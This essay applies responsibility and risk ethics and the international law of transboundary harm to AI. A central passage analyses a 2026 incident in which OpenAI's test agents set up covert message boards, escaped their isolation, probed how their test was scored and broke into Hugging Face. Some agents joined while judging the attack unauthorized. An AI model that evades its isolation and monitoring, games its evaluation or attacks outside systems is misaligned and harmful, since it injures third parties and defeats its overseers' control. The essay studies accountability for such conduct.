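The political philosopher Iris Marion Young thought that looking for culprits was an inadequate response to some injustices. Her best-known example was clothing made in sweatshops. An owner who locks the fire exits has done wrong and should be punished, but punishing one owner doesn't remove the pressures on the whole industry. Owners compete for orders from brands that want low prices, the brands compete for shoppers, and governments fear that strict labour laws will drive the factories abroad.

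In her "social connection model", set out in a 2006 article and in *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), everyone who takes part in the processes that produce an injustice shares a forward-looking responsibility to change them. They usually have to do so together. Young gave four criteria for deciding who should do what:

- **Power:** a large clothing brand can change conditions in a factory more easily than one shopper can.
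- **Privilege:** people who gain from the arrangement, such as buyers of cheap clothes, can better afford to change their habits.
- **Interest:** the workers have the strongest reason to want change, so they also share the task.
- **Collective ability:** unions, churches and student groups already have members and meetings, and can act sooner than strangers.

Interest is the hardest criterion to accept, because it gives work to the victims. Young argued that victims know most about what is wrong, and that outsiders who act without them may make things worse.

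In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum objects that Young lets people off too easily. Someone who has a responsibility to act today and does nothing will have failed by tomorrow, so it is odd to keep talking only about the future. Young did keep ordinary blame and liability for identifiable wrongdoers, such as the owner who locks the exits. She was reluctant to blame everyone else because people who feel accused tend to defend themselves and stop cooperating. That is a reason to choose words tactfully, but it does not answer Nussbaum's point that someone who repeatedly ignores a fair share of the work becomes guilty of something.

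### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI gives its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI without taking payment. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove non-public information, and their investigation did not cover how OpenAI managed the tests. Their findings are therefore better evidence about the agents than about the company.

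OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved and some that were impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared service that supplied software, and later found a way onto the internet. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used this improvised message board and about 700 that joined the attack.

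Their written reasoning shows they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but wrongly assumed the scoring system would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not, so the break-in gained them nothing. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal data and several credentials, and there was no evidence of tampering with the models the public uses.

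OpenAI had several warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found some cases of forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security alert on 27 June led staff to the same kind of activity, and they decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, but the leaders handling the crash did not realize how much the agents had been communicating. By the next day the agents had a new message board. OpenAI stopped the tests only after another alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.

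### Applying the conditions

Many people and organizations contributed to the break-in, and the doubt about blaming them differs from one to the next.

| Contributor | Contribution | Condition most in doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agents | Carried out the break-in | Agency |
| Staff who trained the main model | Trained it to persist and to work with other agents | Knowledge |
| Staff who set up the test | Ran it with fewer safeguards and without monitoring the agents' reasoning | Knowledge |
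| Staff who saw warnings in May and June | Let the activity go on | Knowledge, perhaps freedom |
| Whoever restarted the tests in July | Resumed after a partial repair | Knowledge |
| OpenAI as a company | Decided how to test, and how staff should report problems | None clearly |
| The designers of the test | Included impossible tasks by mistake | Wrongdoing |
| JFrog, which made the shared service's software | Supplied software with flaws nobody had found | Knowledge |
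| Hugging Face users | Left login credentials exposed online | Knowledge |
| Hugging Face | Had flaws in its own systems | Wrongdoing |

The agents come closer to meeting the conditions for blame than the machines Matthias discussed. They caused the harm, and some of them wrote that the attack was probably unauthorized before joining it. Others wrote that it was unethical and took no part, so joining was not the only option. But METR found that over 90% of the agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in. One agent paused over the attack, then went ahead after another posted the word "GO". A system so easily redirected probably does not grasp reasons in the way blame requires. Blaming an agent would also achieve little, because it has no money to pay victims and OpenAI could lock away the model without blaming it, as it did.

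The responsibility of the people involved depends mostly on what they knew. The team in May had seen part of the problem, the staff in June had seen more, and the leaders in July had the authority to keep the tests closed but didn't know the full extent of the problem. This resembles the case of the engineer and her manager. OpenAI as a whole had the information and the power to act on it, so it is reasonable to hold the company responsible even if no employee met every condition.

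OpenAI has not published who approved what, so it is uncertain whether this is a problem of many hands in the 2015 sense. If one executive knew about the May and June warnings and still approved the restart, that person is to blame in the ordinary way. The 2012 definition is easier to apply. After the incident, OpenAI wrote clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Before that, it seems that some of these tasks were not clearly assigned to anyone.

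Matthias's argument has some force for the first message, on 12 May, when an agent left a note asking others for a missing file, because few people would have predicted that. The argument is much weaker by July. OpenAI did not know which company its agents would attack, but its staff had already seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over internal software. The agents were also easier to control than Matthias assumes in his second premise. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. The company improved that system with hindsight, so this estimate may overstate how well it would have worked. Even so, OpenAI was already monitoring most of its internal coding agents and had left these tests out of that monitoring.

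### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that the company used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safety practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His claim is a legal version of the reply to Matthias that people still choose to use the machine. No court has yet ruled on it.

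Bonta relies on California's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the general public. Neither requires him to identify a guilty engineer, so the suit avoids the obstacle that defeated the *Herald of Free Enterprise* prosecution. Courts disagree about how far public nuisance extends. A California appeals court applied it to makers of lead paint in 2017, while Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers.

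Bonta wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it repay money that others lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. California says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each counted as one violation, the penalties would come to little more than $200,000, which OpenAI would hardly notice. A court might count violations differently, for instance one for every person misled. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, adds that Bonta wants the company to give up profits from its risky practices. Losing those profits, or being placed under an order about how it may run tests, would probably matter more than the penalties.

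OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is a weak moral excuse, because a company is not innocent just because its competitors take the same risks. But if other laboratories ran similar tests with no better protection, that could affect whether OpenAI fell below a reasonable standard of care.

Beck's account fits part of this dispute. OpenAI has not denied its role. It called the incident a "warning shot" and admitted that it should have responded to some signs sooner. But it holds nearly all the evidence, and outside experts who need its permission to see that evidence are in a weak position to establish fault. California alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has been open and points to its technical report and METR's. METR's researchers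 wanted to quote more of the agents' raw reasoning than the thirty passages OpenAI allowed. They also acknowledged that fear of discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some judgement calls in their report, though they stood by its conclusions.

On 21 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Ten days later, he said victims should be able to sue the companies behind such AI systems, as Boursorama's *Incident OpenAI* (2026) reports. The two statements are consistent because someone may be liable for harm they did not intend.

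Young's criteria identify tasks that a lawsuit would miss. OpenAI has the most power to prevent a repetition, and it now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. JFrog and OpenAI worked together to confirm and repair the flaws in the shared software. Other AI companies have a task too. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it had to use GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The providers had done nothing wrong, but they are the ones who could let verified defenders make such requests.

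OpenAI's statement that the risks "will require the attention of the whole industry" is close to Young's idea of shared responsibility and is probably true. OpenAI would also benefit if the public accepted the statement as a substitute for the company's own liability, which is the danger Nussbaum saw in Young's model.

### Where the parties were

OpenAI is based in California, and the state's attorney general, Bonta, says he secured its commitment to stay there (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Hugging Face is an American company headquartered in New York, with a large office in Paris. The main damage therefore originated with one American company and fell on another, and American courts have power over both. Hugging Face's disclosure does not give the location of the affected servers or of the people whose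 private data the agents reached. OpenAI mentions servers in four regions but does not name the regions. If some of the data's owners live in Germany, for example, part of the harm crossed a national border.

The risk extended beyond the United States, where the harm occurred. Once the agents had internet access, they looked for services that might hold useful information, and nothing limited their search to one country. If the most promising service had been in Lyon or Seoul, the victims would have been French or Korean, and California's attorney general would have had less reason to act for them.

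The European Union has taken an interest for another reason: OpenAI sells its models there. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the EU's AI Office has demanded information from OpenAI and from Anthropic, whose model had entered three outside organizations without permission. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, a few weeks after the break-in. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover testing because it exempts research.

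OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. A version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was already on sale, but the model that did most of the damage was for internal use only. If the Act exempts models that never reach the market, a company in California could expose Europeans to a dangerous test without any duty under the Act to tell European regulators.

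## Imposing risk on people in other countries

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but they might have broken into a company in Lyon instead. Nobody in Lyon lost anything, so people there have a complaint only if exposing someone to a risk can wrong them even when no harm follows.

### Risk without harm

Most people think it can be wrong to impose a risk even if no harm results. A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger does wrong, even if the gun only clicks and the stranger never finds out. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of an engineer who knows that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load and leaves it as it is, and the load crosses safely. If only actual outcomes mattered, she did the right thing, and nobody could have known beforehand what the right thing was.

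Philosophers disagree about why imposing a risk wrongs someone. Claire Finkelstein argued in a 2003 article that being at risk is itself a harm. But it is hard to say what the sleeping stranger has lost if he wakes up just as he would have anyway. John Oberdiek, in *Imposing Risk* (2017), thinks the victim loses some freedom. Someone who lays traps in a field takes away safe paths across it, even from a walker who happens to miss every trap. This explains the wrong even when no one is injured, but it is less convincing for tiny risks, which leave nearly every path as safe as before.

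### Two rules that fail

If the right not to be killed included a right against any risk of being killed, it would forbid driving, because everyone who drives through a town puts pedestrians at some risk. Asking permission would not help. It would lead to what Hansson calls a "society of stalemates", in which each pedestrian could veto the driver and the driver could veto the pedestrians' coal fires.

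We could instead ignore risks below some cut-off, such as one in a million. Hansson cites the philosopher Robert Nozick's objection that traditional theories of rights have no threshold for small harms. They hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so it is unclear how they could justify a threshold for small probabilities. Hansson thinks small harms and small probabilities need not be treated alike, but he agrees that the cut-off would have to come from outside these theories. Small risks also add up, as in Parfit's example of the reactor parts.

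The opposite rule, which is standard in risk analysis, permits a risk whenever total benefits exceed total costs. Hansson tests it on a gas leak in a chemical factory. The managers can send in the only available repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion after he finishes the job. Or they can release the gas, which gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying:

- sending the repairman: 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 expected deaths;
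- releasing the gas: 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 expected deaths.

The rule requires the managers to send him. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse, because it may be unfair to put so much of the danger on one man. The rule also ignores who benefits, so it would let a factory endanger its neighbours for the sake of customers far away. Similarly, the earlier test of whether a precaution is worth its cost to the world, d × H > c, does not show whether the people left exposed have been treated fairly.

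### A fair system of risk-taking

Hansson's own view starts from a presumption that nobody may expose other people to risk. A benefit to the person exposed might override it, but with that exception alone, the presumption would still forbid most driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's drive.

He therefore considers exchanges. If everyone may drive, each person accepts a risk from the others and gets to drive in return. In a less direct exchange, you might live near a factory that makes something only other people use, while those people live near a factory that makes something you use. Each of you bears a small risk for the other's benefit, and you may both be better off.

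An exchange can benefit everyone and still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which one class lives in safety while another does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. He concludes that a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed.

Hansson calls this proposal preliminary, and what it permits depends largely on how broadly we define the system. The owner of a polluting factory could say that its neighbours benefit from modern industry as a whole, which gives them medicine and electricity. A definition that broad could justify almost any risk, but one that includes only the factory would rule out the harmless exchange between the two neighbourhoods. We need a way to decide which people and activities belong to the same system.

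### Whether foreigners belong

Haines (2016), in *Risk, Consent, and Externalities*, uses institutions to test whether imposing a risk is fair. In his example, a citizen drives a car that meets her country's emission standards but still does some harm to other citizens. She can regard this as fair if the law limits the pollution, compensates people who suffer from it and gives them a voice in setting the standards. Haines argues that people protected in these three ways hypothetically consent to the risk, meaning they would rationally prefer this arrangement to a world with neither the risk nor the protections. He thinks this holds even for someone who opposes cars on principle.

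A driver's car contributes to floods in Bangladesh, where her government doesn't protect people as it protects its own citizens. Haines concludes that states have stricter duties not to endanger foreigners than not to endanger their own citizens. This reverses the common view that we owe more to compatriots.

Haines disputes that countries consent to the present arrangements through treaties. Any country can refuse to sign a treaty, so the lack of an agreement on emissions does not show that Bangladesh accepts the emissions. Some governments do not represent their people, and others sign because a stronger country has threatened them.

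Still, people in different countries do share some systems of risk-taking. Aircraft from one country fly over homes in another, and nearly every state has joined the 1944 convention under which governments agree on common safety standards. Treaties provide compensation for passengers, and most countries' airlines can use one another's airspace. A farmer who never flies benefits less than a business traveller, but the system is still recognizably shared. This is less true of climate change. Bangladesh takes part in the UN negotiations, and in 2022 governments agreed to create a fund for climate losses, but pledges to it have been tiny compared with the damage.

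Haines thinks a country that imposes such risks should stop, help build adequate international institutions, or admit the people it endangers as immigrants. On his view, Australia, for example, would owe Bangladeshis entry. Those who moved would gain a vote and access to Australian courts. Migration would do little for those who stayed, and it would not protect anyone from a disaster that struck Australia too.

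### Exporting hazards

Amatex, a Pennsylvania asbestos company, closed its American plants and opened others just across the border in Mexico. The workers there had no respirators, nobody monitored the dust, and the company told them nothing about the danger. In "Exporting Hazards" (1981), Henry Shue argued that companies may not do this, because no institution has a right to inflict harm to keep its costs down, whether at home or abroad. In his view, weak local laws do not excuse a company either, because a poor country that tightens its rules alone may lose the investment to another.

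Shue stressed that asbestos dust is likely to cause physical, irreversible and often fatal damage, which workers without doctors or information can neither foresee nor detect in time. His argument is harder to apply to small risks. American pollution rules also accept some danger to Americans in return for cheaper production, so a critic can ask how likely harm must be before imposing a risk counts as inflicting harm.

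The usual reply is that a poor country may reasonably accept more danger in return for growth. In a 1992 memorandum, the World Bank economist Lawrence Summers argued for a market in which rich countries would pay poor ones to take hazardous waste. *Joanne Linnerooth-Bayer looks at whether risk can be traded globally* explains the economist's reasoning that both sides gain if the receiving country knows what it is accepting, has suitable facilities and gets adequate compensation, which it can spend on reducing worse risks. For example, if a waste site would kill 10 people a year but the payment would buy clean water that saves 200, banning the trade would lead to 190 more deaths a year.

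This argument is serious, but Amatex met none of its conditions. Even when a government knows the risks, the people living near the site may not get the clean water. A dangerous factory may be better for workers than no factory, but the company could often run a safer one and still make a profit. The case for accepting the danger is strongest when safety equipment would cost so much that nobody would build the factory.

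A government can accept a risk only on behalf of its own people. If a country takes in waste and the waste stays there, it can at least claim to have chosen the risk itself. But a country that welcomes unregulated AI laboratories in order to grow faster may also be risking its neighbours' safety.

### A say for everyone affected

Perhaps people in neighbouring countries should have a say in decisions that put them at risk. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should be able to take part in making it. The political scientist Robert Dahl defended a version of this principle in 1970, but the idea goes back to a maxim of Roman law that what touches all must be approved by all.

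Taken literally, the principle gives too many people a vote. Nozick imagined four men who each propose marriage to the same woman. Her choice will affect all four deeply, but nobody thinks the five of them should vote on it. In 2007, Robert Goodin pointed out that we also can't limit the vote to people whom a decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. A parliament's decision on a nuclear power station may affect millions of foreigners if it approves the station, but few if it rejects it. If we include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, nearly everyone in the world gets a vote on nearly everything.

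Several narrower versions avoid this result. One gives a vote only to people bound by a state's laws. This is easy to apply but would have given residents of Copenhagen no say over the Swedish reactors at Barsebäck, just across the water. Carol Gould's version gives people abroad some input when a decision affects their basic human rights, which would include Copenhagen's residents and exclude the disappointed suitors. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey would give people power in proportion to what they have at stake, so someone 20 kilometres from a reactor would have more influence than someone 1,000 kilometres away. Gould's version seems the most useful for dangerous technologies, although somebody would still have to decide how likely a threat to basic rights must be before it counts.

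People in other countries could have a say without a veto, for example through access to information, a right to object before a decision, or a seat on the body that sets the rules.

### Risk, benefit and a say

A fair share of the risk, a fair share of the benefit and a say in the decision are separate things. Suppose a laboratory near a border exposes people on both sides to the same one-in-100,000 yearly chance of death, but only the home country gets the medicines it develops. If the laboratory sends free medicine to the people across the border, the exchange may become fair, but they still have no say in the risk they face. Giving them seats on the laboratory's board would not guarantee them the medicine, since the other members could outvote them.

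Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading AI systems. Living elsewhere would not protect people from the worst disasters these systems could cause. Exposure to lesser harms, such as AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, depends partly on wealth. Beck expected modern risks to reach everyone eventually, but Francot and de Vries note in *Justice Unbound* that Western states are better able to protect themselves.

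The benefits of AI have spread widely. In Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, 54% of people said products and services using AI had already changed their lives, and 62% of workers said AI had saved them time in the past year. That share was 70% among workers with high incomes and 54% among those in low-income households. These figures are self-reported and leave out profits and tax revenue, which go mainly to the countries where the companies are based.

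People who use AI developed in other countries have little say over how it is developed. Kenya can ban an American chatbot, and the European Union can set conditions for selling one there, but neither can decide what an American company trains or tests in the United States. Even citizens of a country that develops AI may have little say. Chinese citizens, for example, cannot vote out their government.

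The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal assume that the global governance of AI should be at least minimally democratic and fair, and they set three standards for any theory of what this means. One is that it should consider democratic values, political bodies and decision-making together. For example, a company might invite charities from fifty countries to comment on its safety rules. Whether this makes the rules more democratic depends on whom the charities represent and whether the company has to listen.

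Their second standard is that fairness covers how the benefits and burdens of AI are distributed, as well as how AI systems treat individuals. A lending program could treat Kenyan and American applicants alike while nearly all the profits went to California. Finally, they argue that justice requires changing a range of basic institutions, not only the rules about AI. Taxation and labour law are plausible examples. These standards would rule out a theory that considered only biased algorithms, but they don't settle who should have a say before a company trains a dangerous model.

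### Models that outsiders cannot see

Foreigners find it especially hard to judge the risks of models that companies have not released. Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that both companies have models far more powerful than those they sell, and that these have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. People inside the companies are well placed to know, but outsiders cannot check what they say.

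Some people involved favour keeping the strongest models inside the companies. This would keep the models away from criminals, but it could leave people in other countries worse off, because they would lose the use of the models and still face the danger of one escaping. In the Hugging Face break-in, a model for internal use did most of the damage. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic was using heavily for coding and other work but did not plan to release.

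Outsiders can still gain from such models. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and anyone can build on a published proof. Whether such gains are a fair return depends on the size of the risk, which the companies understand better than the people they expose to it. Fortune (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a departing Anthropic researcher, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling as they race towards "self-improving superintelligence". People abroad cannot withdraw from that gamble as Coxon did by resigning.

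### Why a survey is not consent

Ipsos found that people in Asia and Latin America were on average more excited about AI products and more likely to think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. People in Europe and North America were more likely to be nervous. A developer might conclude that much of Asia has accepted the risks.

But the Ipsos survey asked about products and services that use AI. Someone can look forward to a better translation app and still object to tests of a model that its developers struggle to control. The survey also found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common worldwide, often in the same people. Respondents who know nothing about an unreleased model cannot give informed consent to its risks.

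Even a poll with better questions could not establish consent, because consent requires a chance to refuse, and a respondent's answer does not affect whether an AI project goes ahead. One person's approval also cannot override another's objection. Even if 70% of patients approve of an operation, a surgeon still has to ask the next patient. Elections do bind people who voted for the losing side, but those people took part in a procedure that settled the matter, and they can try to reverse the result next time.

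Surveys can be evidence against a claim that everyone would agree on which risks to accept. Ipsos found that 49% of people thought AI's potential benefits outweighed its environmental costs, while 39% disagreed. Hansson doubts that hypothetical consent can justify imposing risks, because nobody has shown that people with different attitudes to uncertainty would reach such an agreement. Better-informed people might agree more, so disagreement in a survey does not prove him right, but it gives developers little reason to assume that they would.

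Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. But those governments have no authority over AI laboratories in San Francisco or Beijing.

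## What states owe one another

International law requires states to take reasonable care that activities under their jurisdiction do not cause significant harm in other countries. Lawyers usually trace this duty to the Trail Smelter arbitration, a dispute between the United States and Canada over smoke from a Canadian smelter. A government has no authority over a laboratory abroad, but it may have a claim against the state responsible for regulating that laboratory if the state fails to take such care and harm results.

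### The Trail smelter

A smelter in Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles north of the American border, produced lead and zinc. Wind carried its sulphur dioxide down the Columbia River valley into Washington State, where it damaged crops, trees and soil. The company offered to buy affected land, but Washington's constitution restricted foreign ownership, so the company and the farmers could not make the kind of bargain Coase described. The American government took up the farmers' complaint instead.

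Under a 1935 treaty with the United States, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for damage done before 1932, and the two countries set up a tribunal to deal with later damage. The three arbitrators, an American, a Canadian and a Belgian, spent six days inspecting the valley in 1937 and then heard evidence in three cities. They still thought the data inadequate for a permanent ruling, according to the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941), which reprints their decisions. In 1938 they awarded the United States $78,000 for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. The United States had asked for about $2 million.

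In its final decision, in March 1941, the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence for it is clear and convincing. It found no new damage, but it ordered the smelter to limit its emissions according to the weather. Compensation would be due for any later harm from the fumes, even if the smelter had obeyed the limits.

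The Trail Smelter arbitration is a narrower precedent than its fame suggests. Canada had accepted responsibility by treaty before the tribunal met, and the treaty required the arbitrators to apply American law alongside international law. The pollution also came from a single known source, and automatic recorders along the valley measured the sulphur dioxide.

### Mines in the Corfu Channel

A state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". The International Court of Justice stated this rule in 1949, in a case between Britain and Albania. In October 1946 two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, in the channel between the mainland and the Greek island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors had died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but the Court held Albania responsible. It reasoned that nobody could have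 laid them so close to the shore without the Albanian authorities noticing, and that those authorities had warned no one.

The Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence, because a victim can rarely investigate on another state's territory. It also held that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the channel for mines without permission three weeks after the explosions. A threatened state therefore cannot simply enter another state's territory to remove the danger. The Court awarded Britain about £844,000, but Albania did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

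### From repairing harm to preventing it

At Trail and Corfu, judges dealt with harm that had already happened. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out what a state should do beforehand in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Under the articles, a state must require authorization for activities that risk significant harm abroad and base each authorization on an assessment of the possible harm. It must also cooperate with the states likely to be affected, which may help design the precautions but cannot veto the activity.

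The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them (Pemmaraju, 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). But the basic duty to prevent harm is also part of customary law, the binding rules that arise when states generally follow a practice and regard it as legally required.

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025) applied this duty to greenhouse gases. Climate change is a much harder case than Trail because every country contributes to it. The Court still thought it possible to assess each state's contribution and hold that state responsible for its own failures. According to Freshfields' *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*, the duties include regulating private companies. Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict* adds that states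 owe these duties to the international community as a whole, so a state may be able to object to a breach even if it is not the main victim.

Advisory opinions are not binding, but this one carries unusual weight. According to the American Society of International Law, it was only the fifth unanimous advisory opinion in the Court's nearly 80 years. A government can no longer easily argue that the duty applies only to harm from a single source, such as one chimney.

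### How much care is due

The duty of due diligence requires a state to take reasonable care, not to guarantee that no harm will occur, so a court looks at the state's conduct. In 1986, after a fire at a Sandoz warehouse near Basel sent chemicals into the Rhine, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry carefully enough.

Weak domestic law is a poor excuse for failing to prevent harm to another state. During the American Civil War, British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, and the United States later claimed compensation. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators who heard the claim objected in 1872 that a state must also amend its laws if they are inadequate. By the same reasoning, a government could not excuse a reckless AI test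 just by pointing out that none of its laws applied.

How strict the standard is depends partly on what the government knew or should have known. States are not responsible for consequences nobody could have foreseen. But they have a continuing duty to find out which activities are dangerous, so a government that never asks what its laboratories are doing cannot use its ignorance as a defense.

Some governments are less able to find out about risks on their territory. Pemmaraju, who led the Commission's work on the subject from 1997, describes how developing countries objected to a proposal to presume that states know about such risks. They had in mind the Bhopal disaster of 1984, when gas escaped from a pesticide plant in India controlled by the American company Union Carbide and killed thousands of people. A poor country may have legal authority over such a plant without the experts to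 assess it or much practical control over its management. Similarly, Kenya could inspect an American company's data centre in Nairobi, but staff in California might decide which AI models ran there.

The Commission expects every state to act as a "good Government" would. It expects more of rich states with developed institutions than of poor ones, but poverty does not remove the duty. The United States would face a high standard because of its wealth and its power over the leading laboratories.

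States must also take more care when the danger is greater. Suppose that each year one plant has a 50% chance of doing $20 million of damage abroad, and another has a one-in-10,000 chance of doing $100 billion. The expected damage is $10 million a year in both cases. A rule that covered only likely harm would ignore the second plant, although an accident there could ruin a neighbouring country.

The 2001 articles therefore cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. They exclude a very low probability of harm that would be merely significant, since otherwise nearly every activity would need a permit. The Commission adds that prevention is preferable because compensation often cannot restore what people have lost. It also thinks states may have to act before the science is certain if the damage could be serious or irreversible. This matters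 for AI catastrophes, whose probability is unknown. But a disaster that is merely imaginable would not be enough, because a properly informed person would still have to see a real risk.

McIntyre observes in *The Current State of Development of the No Significant Harm Principle* that the standard can be uncertain in practice. A government can list all the relevant factors and still not know whether it should inspect a laboratory once a year or once a week.

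### Harm that is nobody's fault

Suppose a virus escapes from a laboratory and makes people ill in the country next door. If the state where the laboratory is located had ignored warnings about broken air filters, it breached its duty and owes reparation. But if it inspected the laboratory regularly, the staff followed good rules, and a filter failed in a way nobody could have predicted, the state did nothing wrong. Its neighbours then cannot claim from it for a breach, even though they are just as ill.

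The International Law Commission began work on this second kind of case in 1978, because its rules on state responsibility covered only wrongful acts. One proposal would have made states strictly liable, meaning liable without fault, but Pemmaraju reports that opponents objected because the activities were lawful. In 1996, a Commission working group produced a draft that started from the idea that an innocent victim should not have to bear the entire loss. The Commission's 2006 principles ask states to ensure prompt and adequate compensation, normally from the operator and without proof of fault. The principles are recommendations, and the Commission deliberately left claims for breach of the duty of prevention unaffected.

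States have accepted strict liability for a few activities. Under a 1972 treaty, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object does on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

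It is less clear whether a state can breach its duty if no harm follows. In *'Handle with Care'*, a study of how due diligence applies to AI, Coco and Dias (2024) argue that a breach arises only after harm occurs and the state fails to compensate the victim. But in 2015 the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had violated international law by building a road along the Nicaraguan border without first assessing its environmental impact, even though Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. A state can thus wrong its neighbour by skipping a required precaution, much as Hansson's engineer did wrong by leaving the bridge as it was.

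### Testing the duty on AI

If OpenAI's agents had broken into a hospital in Lyon instead of Hugging Face and shut down the hospital's computers, France might have accused the United States of failing to prevent the attack.

It would first have to show that the activity was under American jurisdiction. This would be easy, because the company is in California and the Commission treats territory as conclusive. If some of the computers were in Ireland, Ireland would have a duty too. Jurisdiction would be harder to show for an open-weight model. The United States has jurisdiction over an American company's decision to publish the model, but not over a criminal who runs a copy in another country.

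France would then have to show that the risk was foreseeable. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in May and June, but a company's knowledge is not automatically its government's. Under the *Corfu Channel* rule, France would need to prove that the American authorities knew or should have known about the agents' conduct. The duty to prevent significant harm is less demanding here because it can apply as soon as a properly informed observer would recognize the risk, even if no official had heard of that particular test.

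Coco and Dias think governments have already been warned about AI failures, because the unpredictability of AI is well documented. In their example, a state that lets its companies use facial recognition abroad on ethnic groups whose faces the software was not trained to recognize should expect mistakes. Their argument works well for such specific and familiar failures. It goes too far if it means that every failure of every AI system is foreseeable, since states would then be responsible for almost anything. However, a government that learned of the Hugging Face break-in could hardly call a similar attack the following year unforeseeable.

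The harm must also be significant, which the Commission defines as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. It must have a real and measurable effect on something like health, property or industry. Shutting down a hospital would clearly qualify. A chatbot's false statement about one Australian mayor probably would not, but defamation of thousands of candidates by the same system before an election might.

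Even if France proved all this, the United States could argue that it had taken reasonable care. A court might ask whether anyone in government had to approve such tests, whether the rules required companies to isolate their agents, and how quickly officials acted once they knew. If nobody in government had looked at these tests, that defense would be weak.

### Physical consequences

The 2001 articles are further limited to activities that could cause harm "through their physical consequences". The Commission added these words to keep the subject manageable, and in particular to exclude harm from monetary and socio-economic policies. The harm must also arise from the physical nature of the activity. The Commission gives the example of a weapons stockpile, where the articles cover the risk of an accidental explosion but not the risk that somebody later uses the weapons in a war.

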